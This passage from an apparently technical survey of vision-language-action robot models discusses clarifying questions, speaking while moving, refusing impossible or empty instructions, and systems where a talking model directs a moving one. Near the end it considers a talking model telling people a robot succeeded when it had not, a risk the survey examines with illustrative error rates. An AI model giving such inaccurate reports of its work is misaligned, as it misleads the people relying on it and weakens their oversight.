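The policy may not even choose the more likely cup every time. Suppose that, in scenes that looked the same, "the cup" meant the left cup in 60% of the recordings and the right cup in the other 40%. A policy that reproduces these proportions reaches left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, whatever the person means. It is correct in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, which gives it an expected value of 0.4, compared with 2 for always reaching left.

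A robot can learn by imitation to ask questions if its demonstrations include them, as OneTwoVLA's did. Other developers have used language models to generate the conversations.

### Invented conversations

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two networks that both start from PaliGemma. The high-level network receives camera images and the person's words, typed or transcribed from speech. It writes a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", and can add a reply to the person. A program plays the reply through a speech synthesiser, removes it from the text and sends the command to π0, which moves the robot. The high-level network runs again every second, or immediately if the person says something.

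To create training data, the researchers cut recordings of remotely operated robots into skills lasting one to three seconds. They then gave a large vision-language model the images and the name of the skill, and had it invent what a person might have said beforehand and what the robot might have answered. For instance, the person might say they are lactose intolerant, and the robot might promise to leave out the cheese.

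Training on these invented conversations made Hi Robot better at following what people said. A version trained without them ignored remarks such as "this is not trash" and used ingredients that the person had ruled out. In tests on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, Hi Robot's commands fitted the person's wishes and the scene far more often than GPT-4o's did when it controlled the same π0 policy.

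It is less clear whether the robot learned when to speak. The evaluators scored the commands and the objects that ended up in the right place, but not the replies. This problem is common. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) finds no standard measures of interaction quality for two-armed robots of this kind.

The data also limit what the network can learn about asking questions, because each conversation leads up to a movement that an operator had already made. They never show what would have happened if the robot had asked a question instead. And because the network produces its reply together with a command, the arm waits for an answer only if the command makes it wait.

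The robot in *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) can ask questions before it moves. Its planner, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, receives an image and an instruction such as "Put the fruit on the plate", and first writes a special token that marks the instruction as clear or ambiguous. If the instruction is ambiguous, the arm stays still while the planner asks questions. Once the planner has worked out a precise instruction, a separate module generates the movements.

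A large language model wrote 1,150 practice dialogues for the planner, based on 410 images, and people checked them. The movement module learned from 410 demonstrations. In 220 trials across 11 real tasks, the robot received vague instructions and succeeded 82.7% of the time. π0 succeeded 79.1% of the time with precise instructions from the start. Giving the new system precise instructions as well barely changed its success rate, so having to ask reduced its accuracy by almost nothing, though it took extra time that the success rates do not include.

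The planner kept its ability to clarify instructions only because the researchers froze it before training the movement module. When they also trained even part of the planner on movements, it lost that ability and the robot failed every pick-and-place trial. With a frozen planner, the robot succeeded in 93% of trials. Other teams found the same kind of forgetting in question answering, but the loss here was especially complete. The remedy again is to give speaking and moving separate training signals.

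The results don't show that the robot asks only when it should. Every task in the main test began with an ambiguous instruction, so a robot that always asked would have done well. The planner also learned to recognise ambiguity, which is different from judging whether a question is worth asking. A person who says "put the fruit on the plate" may not care which fruit the robot picks, in which case it doesn't need to ask.

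*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) describes training against this mistake in models that answer questions about images. The model learns from pairs of responses in which the better one asks for clarification if the question is ambiguous and answers directly if it is clear. Robot developers could build similar pairs from clear and ambiguous instructions. Some training of this kind seems necessary, since *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimate how well they understand vague requests.

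### Rewarding useful questions

Reinforcement learning can teach a robot to ask questions without any demonstrations of asking. Ramrakhya and colleagues used it to train a policy in simulated homes, where a person might ask for a cup without saying which of several they mean. The policy receives the instruction, past camera images, its earlier actions and the answers to its questions. At each step it either chooses one of 116 skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the coffee table, or asks a question in words.

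This is the closest match to the single set of options in the formal account. The policy writes skills and questions with the same vocabulary and the same weights. Like RT-2, it masks invalid output, but its mask permits both questions and actions, so the network chooses between them. However, the skills are only names, which the simulator carries out perfectly, and the network never produces arm movements.

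At each step the policy receives the reward

r = r₁ (task completed) + r₂ (subgoal reached) + r₃ (useful question) − r₄ (too many questions) − r₅

Each term in brackets is 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise, and r₅ is a small cost for every step. A language model with full information about the simulated home worked out which subgoals and questions would help. The researchers also trained the policy with simpler rewards, and trained another by imitating about 40,000 computer-generated runs that included questions:

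| Training | Success in unfamiliar homes | Questions asked for each one needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for completing the task | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Reward for subgoals | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| Imitation of generated runs | 48.2% | 1.5 |

According to the formal account, a reward for completing the task should be enough, because a good question improves the result and so increases the reward. The first row is consistent with this, since completing a task takes a long series of correct choices, and a policy that never happens to make them all receives no reward to learn from. The second row is more informative. Rewarding the policy for reaching and picking up the right object did lead it to ask questions, but it asked almost four times as many as it needed and still usually failed. Rewarding useful questions directly improved the results.

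Even the best policy asked more than twice as many questions as necessary. The researchers could adjust how often it asked by changing the number of questions allowed before a penalty applied. A higher limit led to more success but also more questions, so a developer could train a robot with a low limit for people who dislike interruptions, or a high limit for people who dislike mistakes.

The method would be difficult to use in a real home. Rewarding useful questions requires knowing in advance which object the person wants, which is easy only in a simulator. The policy could ask only three kinds of question, about an object's appearance, location or size, and a simulated user answered yes or no. When the homes contained more look-alike objects than in training, success fell to 65.2%.

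### Talking while moving

A person can ask "Which cup?" while walking to the table. If a robot can do this too, each of its options combines something to say with something to do, and it can also choose to say nothing or stay still. Asking a question then delays the robot less, because it can keep moving while it waits for an answer.

Most vision-language-action models neither accept nor produce speech. Developers can put a speech recogniser in front of the model, but transcription adds delay and errors. A model described in *Late Breaking Results* (2026) takes in speech directly and responds three times as fast, with similar success on the LIBERO benchmark.

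*End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELLSA, a full-duplex model, meaning that it can listen while it talks. It can also move at the same time. In each one-second block, ELLSA takes in a second of sound and the current camera images, then outputs eight text tokens or a token for silence, followed by FAST tokens for a second of movement. A speech synthesiser turns the text into sound.

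ELLSA uses two networks with 32 layers each. The speech expert, based on the language model Llama 3.1, processes sound and text, while the action expert processes images and movements. At every layer, each can use the other's internal states through attention, much as π0's action expert draws on its backbone. Every block has room for both speech and movement, so ELLSA can produce them together.

Wang and colleagues trained the two experts separately and then together. The data included hundreds of thousands of spoken questions and answers, 3,386 robot recordings from LIBERO, and combinations of the two, in which someone asks a question while the robot is moving. They generated the spoken instructions and answers with a speech synthesiser. They then compared ELLSA's performance on each activity alone and on both together, always in simulation:

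| Test | Alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, success | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Tasks that vary the objects, success | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Web Questions, correct answers | 39.5% | 32.8% |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 45.2% | 35.1% |

Talking had little effect on easier tasks but lowered success on long ones by 11 points, and the answers got worse as well. A better speech encoder, which processes incoming sound, reduced the relative loss on long tasks from 13.3% to 2.9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from limited capacity rather than the design. Since the encoder handles hearing, some of the loss may also come from hearing a question rather than from answering it. Playing speech that requires no answer while the robot works would separate the two effects.

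Joining the experts lowered success on long tasks even when the robot was silent. The action expert alone completed 94.0% of these tasks, compared with 84.4% for ELLSA, although part of this difference may come from the switch from written to spoken instructions. ELLSA needs about 0.8 seconds to compute each one-second block. With blocks of 0.48 seconds it could respond in roughly half the time, but its success on long tasks fell to 71.6%, probably because shorter runs of movement fit together less smoothly.

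Wang and colleagues also trained single networks to do everything. The best of these completed 60.6% of the long tasks and answered only 9.1% of the TriviaQA questions. This is weaker evidence for separate weights than it seems, because the comparison favours the two experts. At the start, one expert could already converse and the other could already control the robot, while each single network had only one of these skills and about half as many parameters. A fairer test would start from a single network of the same total size with both kinds of pretraining.

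In most of these tests, the spoken questions had nothing to do with the robot's task. In a smaller test, the questions were about the task itself, such as where the black bowl was at that moment, and ELLSA answered 82.5% correctly. Each question had only two or three possible answers, so guesses would also have been right fairly often. The person spoke first in both kinds of test, so the results show that ELLSA can talk while moving but show little about whether it would ask a question of its own when the answer would help.

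*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs two copies of one model on a humanoid robot. While one copy controls a movement, the other listens and can answer a question or interrupt the first. This lets the robot converse while it moves, but requires running a second copy of the model. Some of the speech data are again invented, because an automatic program added stock confirmations such as "Okay, I'll do that" to recordings of movement. These confirmations teach the robot to announce an action but not to judge whether the announcement is useful.

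Two systems from 2026 coordinate speech with other actions more closely in time, but neither is known for handling objects. *DuplexSLA* (2026) describes a model that produces speech and a parallel stream of actions in steps of 160 milliseconds. Its actions are written plans and calls to software tools, so it can look something up while speaking. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) describes MIRA, which runs on a real robot and generates the body movements that accompany its speech. One part of MIRA's controller reacts quickly to interruptions, and another decides more slowly whose turn it is to talk. MIRA's movements are part of its communication, so it has to time them with its words, whereas ELLSA can answer a trivia question and put a pot on the stove as two unrelated tasks.

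## Refusing an instruction and staying still

A policy that outputs only movement can't write that it is unable to help, as a chatbot can when it receives an impossible request. The closest it can come to refusing is to command no movement at every step. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues tested six policies in October 2026 and found that none stayed still when given no task.

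### Six policies without an instruction

The researchers tested the policies in LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on the stove. All ten take place in one kitchen with the same objects, and every task is possible in every scene, so only the instruction determines which one is right. The researchers ran each policy from 200 starting positions, 20 from each task, with normal, empty and meaningless instructions. They used the same random numbers in matching runs, so any difference between those runs came from the wording.

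A run counted as staying still only if the hand moved less than 5 centimetres, touched nothing and completed no task within 300 steps. After each step, a program checked the goals of all ten tasks, whereas the usual LIBERO score covers only the task that belongs to the starting position.

Five of the six checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) were public. Jang and colleagues made the sixth by fine-tuning Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on 200 demonstrations.

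| Checkpoint | Normal instruction: right task completed | Empty: any task completed | "do something": any task | "xxx": any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' version | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
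| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

With an empty instruction, all six models moved in all 200 runs. SmolVLA rarely completed a task, but it touched the stove first in 198 runs. When told to "do something", it usually touched nothing, though its hand still typically travelled about 42 centimetres in those runs.

The usual score would miss most of this because it counts only the task assigned to each starting position. A policy that always carried out the same task would score about 10%, since each task has a tenth of the starting positions. With no instruction, π0.5 scored 9.0% but completed some task in 94.0% of runs, most often putting the bowl on the plate. Nvidia's version of GR00T tended to put the bowl on top of the cabinet. The scenes were identical, so these tendencies must come from the models and their training.

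### What the instruction controls

The two GR00T checkpoints also received instructions for a different task from the one the starting position belonged to. They completed the instructed task in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs, but in only 3.0% and 5.0% when they started from the same positions with an empty instruction, so the words affected what the robot did.

Jang and colleagues then tried instructions that mention objects in the kitchen but describe impossible actions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither checkpoint stayed still in any of the 400 runs. One completed one of the ten ordinary tasks in 61.0% of its runs, and the other did so in 73.0%. The researchers' own version also completed an ordinary task in 63.5% of runs when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. On the two checkpoints, the instruction determined which task the robot attempted but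 had no effect on whether it started.

The researchers attribute the robot's movement after an empty instruction to the training recordings. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. Because the network sees no example where the right output is to hold still, behaviour cloning never penalises it for moving when the instruction is empty.

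All six checkpoints learned from LIBERO demonstrations, and the tests used one simulated kitchen and no real robot. A policy trained on more varied recordings might behave differently. The results on impossible instructions come from two versions of one model. Acting without an instruction would be reasonable in a scene where only one task is possible, but the LIBERO-Goal kitchen has ten possible tasks.

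### Three remedies and where they fail

The simplest safeguard is a line of code that blocks the motors while there is no command, but it works only for an empty instruction. By the researchers' count, it would have prevented 188 unrequested tasks by π0.5 but let through 180 after "do something" and 173 after "xxx". Speech recognition can easily produce such input, for instance by picking up a nearby conversation. Even an empty instruction may not stay empty, because the LeRobot program for running GR00T replaces it by default with "Perform the task."

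Jang and colleagues tested three other remedies. The first put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It stopped none of the six checkpoints, and three completed more unrequested tasks with it than without it. SmolVLA's success rate with normal instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The models seem to have used the sentence as more text for selecting a task, which fits the earlier finding that extra words in the prompt can disable OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers tried only one wording.

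The second remedy is a gate that compares two movements before the robot starts. The policy computes one chunk for the given instruction and another for an empty one, using the same image and noise for both. If the distance d between the chunks is above a threshold τ, the robot may act. Otherwise it holds still for the whole run. To set τ, the researchers computed ten chunks for the same instruction with different noise, measured the distances between them, and repeated this for 50 starting positions. They chose the 95th percentile of these distances so that noise alone would seldom let the robot act.

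For the researchers' version of GR00T, the threshold τ was 1.179. The median distance was well above τ for normal instructions (2.670) and well below it for "do something" (0.227) and "xxx" (0.175). The gate worked for five of the six checkpoints and wrongly stopped at most 5% of their normal instructions.

The gate wrongly blocked 22.0% of normal instructions for π0.5 and wrongly let through 34.0% of the "xxx" runs. Part of the problem is the method itself. If a policy puts the bowl on the plate whenever it has no instruction, then asking it to do so barely changes its movement, and the gate treats the request as empty. One of the three tasks that the gate blocked most was π0.5's default task.

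For the third remedy, the researchers fine-tuned GR00T to hold still. During training, they replaced 15% of the instructions with an empty string, a vague sentence or random letters, and made zero hand movement the correct answer. They trained three policies this way, each with a different random seed. In 1,800 runs with empty or meaningless instructions, these policies never completed a task. The comparison version, trained the same way but without the replacements, completed a task in more than 60% of runs with such instructions. With normal instructions, the three policies' success rates stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. This is good evidence that the lack of training examples for holding still was a large part of the cause.

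But the arms did not reliably stay still. Depending on which vague or meaningless input they received, one of the three policies held still in 87.5% to 100% of runs, another in 25.0% to 81.0%, and the third in only 1.0% to 57.0%. In the other runs, the hand nearly always drifted slowly without touching anything. An error of just 0.17 millimetres per step in one direction can cause this, since it adds up to 5 centimetres over 300 steps. RT-2's binning could cause the same problem, since the smallest shift in the earlier example, 0.2 millimetres, would move the hand 6 centimetres if repeated 300 times.

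The three fine-tuned policies failed more seriously when an instruction looked like a task but named an absent object. None of them ever stayed still, and they completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs, slightly more than the comparison version. They had learned to recognise the kinds of text that went with stillness in training, but not to check whether the robot could carry out the instruction. According to Jang and colleagues, none of the three remedies kept the robot still for such instructions.

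### Failing, stopping and refusing

Other benchmarks can make a policy seem to refuse when it has only failed. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) altered LIBERO instructions to produce 1,413 that contradicted themselves, named missing objects, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. They tested each with and without a request to check it first. For each run, they also had the same policy carry out the original instruction from the same starting position.

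The faulty instructions made all eight policies less likely to complete the original task. The drop was smallest for π0.5, from 94.5% to 77.2%, and largest for OpenVLA, from 78.7% to 22.5%. OpenVLA might therefore appear to refuse most often.

Hou and colleagues examined the runs in which a policy failed with the faulty instruction but succeeded with the original one. On average, the hand still made 59% to 74% of its normal approach to the object, depending on the policy, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. A robot that had declined the instruction would have stayed where it was. The researchers call this continued movement "Failed Persistence", though they note that the runs varied widely and that the term doesn't describe all of them.

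Asking the policies to check the instruction first did not consistently improve results. When asked to check, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often after faulty instructions, but its success rate on valid ones also fell by 38.8 points. OpenVLA showed the same pattern. Both models produce movements with the same vocabulary they use for words, but sharing a vocabulary evidently didn't make a written condition more effective.

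A robot may also have to stop after it has begun. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary policy start a forbidden task and then handed control to one trained not to do it. Some of the trained policies never turned on the stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but did so in every run when they took over halfway. Others left the task unfinished but made the robot drop the bottle it was holding.

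Their remedy trains the policy on moments from throughout the forbidden task, teaching it to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is at each one. Other tasks keep their original movements. With OpenVLA-OFT, completion of the forbidden task after a takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and the robot dropped nothing. The researchers also tested the effect of removing parts of the method on two groups of tasks. With the full method, the policy still completed 96.9% and 93.1% of the permitted tasks in those groups. When they left the permitted tasks out of training, the policy could no longer do any of them.

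These results are much better than those of the fine-tuned GR00T policies, but the problem was easier in one respect. The developers chose each forbidden task in advance and had demonstrations of it, so the policy only had to recognise a known task rather than work out whether an unfamiliar request was possible.

### Declining in words

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a model to answer before it moves. They used the design of LLARVA, a vision-language-action model that generates movements as a sequence of tokens, and added instructions with false premises to the training data. If someone asks the robot to close the safe and there is only a jar, the model should reply that there is no safe and ask whether the person means the jar. If asked to open an elephant, it should say that it can't find one and stop. RT-2's mask rules out this choice between a sentence and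 a movement.

On nine simulated tasks, the model detected every false instruction that named a plausible object. For absurd instructions, the per-task detection rates average 95.6%, although the paper's text gives 97.78%. LLARVA itself detected none of either kind. With valid instructions, the new model succeeded 42.7% of the time and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Learning to reject false instructions therefore did not make the model noticeably worse at carrying out valid ones.

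The combined score in the paper is less informative, because it averages success with valid and false instructions. The new model never managed to close a jar, yet it scored 50% on that task for rejecting all the false requests. (The abstract of the published version also puts the gain in detection at 58.89%, compared with 97.56% in the preprint.)

The high detection rates may also depend on how narrow the test was. With only nine tasks and short, regular instructions, a model could learn without using the image that "elephant" never appears in a valid request. A stricter test would pair the same instruction with two scenes, one with the object and one without it.

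*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds two special tokens, one for acting and one for rejecting, to a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The model reads the instruction and writes a short reply, such as "Sorry, I can not" followed by the task, and then one of the two tokens. The internal state at the acting token guides a separate movement policy. The rejecting token sends that policy a vector of zeros, which stops it.

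For training and testing, Song and colleagues wrote 14,412 faulty instructions. Some named the wrong colour, shape or object, and others were unsafe, nonsensical or beyond the arm's abilities. Each test began with a faulty instruction, followed by five valid ones in unfamiliar wording. The score counts only the valid tasks, so it measures rejection indirectly, by whether the robot has already disturbed the scene. The effect is easiest to see in the first valid task:

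| System | How it declines | Success without a faulty instruction first | Success after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor, a policy without a large language model | Trained to stay still | 65.2% | 43.7% |
| RoboFlamingo, a vision-language-action model | Trained to produce no movement | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o with 3D Diffuser Actor | GPT-4o judges the instruction | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| RationalVLA | Rejecting token | 80.9% | 74.3% |

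RationalVLA did best overall, but mainly because it handled the unfamiliar wording better. The faulty instruction lowered its score by 7 points, compared with 1 point for the system in which GPT-4o made the decision and 16 to 22 points for the two policies trained to stay still. The systems with an explicit decision lost fewer points, but they also had stronger language models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the decision from that of better language understanding.

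On a real arm, Song and colleagues put an impossible request, such as lifting a watermelon that wasn't there, before a valid one. RationalVLA then completed the valid task in 80% of trials, and the GPT-4o system in 8.3%. Wording again explains most of this gap. Without the impossible request, the two systems averaged 85.0% and 16.7% success on similarly reworded tasks.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to refuse to a model that doesn't move the robot itself. Gemini Robotics ER 2, introduced in July 2026, plans tasks, talks to people and calls a vision-language-action model when the robot needs to move. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents ASIMOV-Agentic, a new benchmark that measures whether such planners refuse unsafe calls, predict whether a task is possible, and request human help when uncertain. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*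 (2026) adds that the benchmark covers limits on weight and reach, and decisions to stop or continue.

The announcements give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, but *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. A good score on the benchmark would show that the planner is good at refusing instructions. It would provide little evidence about the movement model, which might still carry out any call it received.

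### A separate channel or more examples

These failures may occur because a policy needs a separate output for declining, such as a sentence or a special token. Alternatively, it may need only examples of when to decline, since it can already keep the robot still.

The comparison with LLARVA is the best evidence that training examples matter. LLARVA could generate text, but without training on false instructions it never objected to one. RT-2 and OpenVLA also have words in their vocabularies, so unmasking those words would probably not be enough to make them refuse sensibly. Training examples without a separate output ended the unrequested tasks in the GR00T experiment and nearly ended the forbidden ones in the experiment with takeovers.

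The GR00T policies' fine-tuning included empty and meaningless text but no absent objects, so their failure with absent objects doesn't necessarily show that examples aren't enough. Hsieh and colleagues did include absent objects in training, and their model detected when an object was absent. GR00T might have learned to stay still in these cases if it had seen them.

A special output can also cause mistakes. *VLN-NF* (2026) describes robots that search a building for something that may not be there. When researchers simply added a "not found" action and trained the robot by imitation, it could give up too early. An object missing from one camera image may be in the next room, so the robot has to search before it has good reason to decline.

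Jang and colleagues go further than either explanation. They want the model that moves the robot to state explicitly, for every input, what it is about to do and whether to start. They present this as a requirement they have adopted rather than a result. To test whether it helps, researchers could train two copies of one policy on the same impossible instructions, teaching one to hold still and the other to produce a rejecting token that stops the motors. They would then test both on kinds of impossible instructions that were missing from training. If both copies declined equally often, the refusals would be due to the training examples rather than the token.

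Even then, the token would have two practical advantages. It can stop the motors completely, whereas a policy that has to keep predicting zero may drift. It can also come with a reason for the refusal, which helps because someone who sees only a motionless arm can't tell whether the robot has rejected the request, is still computing or has broken down, and may repeat an instruction that needs correcting.

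## Systems in which one model talks and another moves

A robot can explain why its arm isn't moving if a separate model handles the conversation. Google DeepMind divides the work this way in Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026. One model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), talks with people, plans the steps of a task and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model, also called Gemini Robotics 2, turns each step into movement. According to Parada, the pair can work through tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

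ER 2 outputs only text and tool calls (*Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture*, 2026), so it can't control a joint directly. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for a program to run a particular function. The function might pass an instruction to the movement model, drive the robot to a named place or search the web. Developers can therefore connect ER 2 to any movement model. Hansen and Xu also connected it to Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, which fetched a popcorn snack on request.

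### One request from start to finish

Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming* shows the path a request takes. Suppose someone says, "Could you get me the blue mug? Careful, the handle is loose."

1. ER 2 receives the sound and at most one camera image per second.
2. It calls a function, named "run_instruction" in Google's example, with a short text such as "pick up the blue mug".
3. The developer's program passes this text to the movement model, which combines it with camera images and moves the arm.
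4. When the arm has finished, the program sends ER 2 a result. In Google's sample code, the whole result is a status field with the value "success".
5. ER 2 calls the next function or writes a message to the person, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud.

Google tells developers to make ER 2 wait for each physical action to end before it chooses the next. Camera images alone don't trigger output, so a program sends a text prompt with the latest image every second. This prompt tells ER 2 to do nothing if the current step is going well, start the next step if the current one is complete, and reset the robot and inform the user if it has achieved the whole goal.

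The prompt has no instruction for a failed step. ER 2 may still detect a dropped mug and order another attempt, since Google designed it to retry failed steps. But the sample code returns "success" whatever the arm did, because it is a placeholder for the developer's own function. If that function only confirms that the movement has ended, ER 2 has to use the camera to check whether the arm is holding the mug. The person then learns of a failure from a model that did not produce the movement.

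### Speech as one of the robot's functions

Google suggests that developers also define a function for speaking, so that ER 2 treats speaking the same way as moving the arm. The function takes a message and a recipient, which can be the user or another robot.

With this arrangement, ER 2 can respond to an unclear request with either a question or a movement, and the network itself chooses between them. RT-2's mask made this choice impossible. Gemini Robotics 2 uses separate weights for talking and moving, but because one network makes this choice, it is closer than RT-2 to Cohen and Perrault's planner, which selects requests and physical acts by the same method. RT-2 was further from the planner even though it used one network for everything.

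However, ER 2 selects only the general action, such as picking up the mug, and the movement model determines where to grip it.

### What the message leaves out

The movement model receives the warning about the loose handle only if ER 2 includes it in the instruction. If ER 2 shortens the request to "Pick up the blue mug," which looks like a good summary, the robot might lift the mug by its handle.

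More information is lost when the moving model reports back to the talking model. A status of "success" doesn't include how firmly the gripper is holding the mug or whether the mug almost slipped. The camera images help, but a mug takes only about 0.4 seconds to fall from a 90-centimetre counter to the floor, so the whole fall can happen between two images.

Hansen and Xu measured how well ER 2 follows a task on video. When it sorted images into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, it was right 57.4% of the time. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time if the levels were equally common. Some of ER 2's errors may be off by only one level. It was better at finding when a particular event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Neither result measures how often ER 2 would tell a person that the robot had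 done something it hadn't.

That depends partly on how often the robot fails. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. Suppose that the talking model judged 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, a figure chosen only for illustration:

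| Task | Robot succeeds | Reports of success that are false | Reports of failure that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a bulb | 92% | 1% | 56% |
| Screwing in a bulb | 36% | 16% | 6% |

The same talking model's reports of success would be reliable for one task and much less reliable for the other. Improving the movement model would reduce false reports of success even if the talking model stayed the same.

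### Subtasks with pictures in π0.7

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, adds pictures to the message. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. An image of the gripper already on the handle shows the grasp to use.

The model that moves the robot has about 5 billion parameters, with 4 billion in a backbone that started as the vision-language model Gemma 3 and 860 million in an action expert. Two other models prepare its input. A high-level policy with the same architecture writes the next subtask. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, then generates subgoal images of what the cameras should show when that subtask is complete. The world model started as BAGEL, an image generator with 14 billion parameters.

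The prompt also includes labels for speed, quality and mistakes. During training, these describe each recording, so the network can learn from clumsy demonstrations without treating them as being as good as skilled ones. When the robot is working, the program always sets quality to the highest level and mistakes to none. The action model receives the overall task as well as the subtask, whereas π0.5 produced its movements without the original instruction. A detail missing from the subtask can therefore still affect the arm's movements if the task description includes it.

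The models run side by side at different speeds:

- The action model computes 50 commands in 38 to 127 milliseconds, depending on how many images it uses. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on robots that run at 50 Hz.
- The world model needs 1.25 seconds and four graphics cards to produce its images. It starts again when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed.

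The robot doesn't have to stop and wait for new images, but the ones it is using may reflect the scene as it was more than five seconds earlier.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with and without these images. The images helped it follow unusual instructions, such as to pick up the object someone would use to eat soup. They were critical when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because all its recordings of that task went in the opposite direction. They made little difference in short, unfamiliar tasks such as wiping a pair of headphones.

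The world model contributes knowledge from its own training on web images and video, so its pictures may help for reasons other than conveying what words can't. To separate the two effects, researchers could have another model describe each generated image in words and give the action model only the description. If the robot still put the food in the fridge, the world model's knowledge would have mattered more than the form of the message. The pictures also can't reliably restore details that the high-level policy leaves out, because the world model receives the subtask but not the person's original request. If the subtask didn't mention the loose handle, the picture could show the gripper holding the handle.

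A person can replace the high-level policy and coach the robot aloud, for example by saying "pick up the sweet potato" and then "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues used such sessions to fine-tune π0.7 itself into a high-level policy. They trained only this instruction-writing part, without any new recordings of movement, and it did roughly as well as the live coach on five unfamiliar tasks.

The high-level policy receives camera images and its earlier subtasks, but no report from the action model. The text it produces goes to the action model. If a step fails, the policy can repeat the subtask, but this design has no message to tell a person about the failure.

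### Fast controllers in Helix and GR00T

Figure's Helix and Nvidia's GR00T N1 also pair a slow model with a fast one, mainly for speed. In Helix, a vision-language model runs at 7 to 9 Hz and a movement policy at 200 Hz, so the policy produces 22 to 29 commands for each update from the slow model. Helix 02, a later version, adds a third layer that runs at 1,000 Hz to keep the robot balanced. In GR00T N1, the slow model runs at 10 Hz and the fast one at 120 Hz, which gives 12 commands per update.

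In both systems, the slow part sends the controller internal vectors instead of sentences. A vector could include details that a sentence would usually leave out, such as the exact angle of a handle. Using vectors also allows gradients from the controller's errors to adjust the language side during training. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so a written sentence normally blocks those gradients, much like the stop-gradient in knowledge insulation.

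| System | Slow part | Fast part | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | ER 2, built from Gemini 3.5 Flash; at most 1 image per second in streaming | Vision-language-action model; rate not disclosed | Instructions in words, then a result |
| π0.7 | High-level policy, about 4 billion parameters; world model, 14 billion | Action model, 5 billion; 2 to 3.3 chunks per second at 50 Hz | Subtasks in words, images and labels |
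| Helix | Vision-language model, 7–9 Hz | Movement policy, 200 Hz | Internal vectors |
| GR00T N1 | Vision-language model, 10 Hz | Action module, 120 Hz | Internal vectors |

The robot doesn't necessarily use the information in a richer message. Jiang and colleagues found that GR00T N1.7 can encode the name of the requested object and still reach for a different one. Vectors are also harder to check than text. A supervisor can read a mistaken instruction such as "pick up the cream cheese" and stop the robot, but would need a trained probe to find the same mistake in a vector.

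Helix and GR00T therefore use one model to interpret an instruction and another to produce the movement. This isn't quite the same as separating talking from moving, because the slow model that interprets the instruction doesn't need to write a reply for the robot to work.

### Two models with a common origin

The model that talks and the model that moves the robot are usually both built from vision-language models, sometimes from the same one. In 2025, Google DeepMind built both models in its first Gemini Robotics pair from Gemini 2.0, and added physical actions to the outputs of one of them. Both language-based parts of π0.7 started as Gemma 3, and both networks in Hi Robot started as PaliGemma.

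This common origin makes ordinary language a convenient way to connect the two models. The movement model already has some ability to interpret "the mug behind the kettle", so engineers don't need to invent a code for every object and action. The common origin also means that both networks process the scene and the words. After the talking model identifies the mug the person means, the movement model has to identify it again from the instruction and its own images, and may pick a different mug.

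### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

Gemini Robotics 2.5, which DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026, keeps the two-model design, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, DeepMind found success rates 30% to 100% higher than with the previous version, depending on the task.

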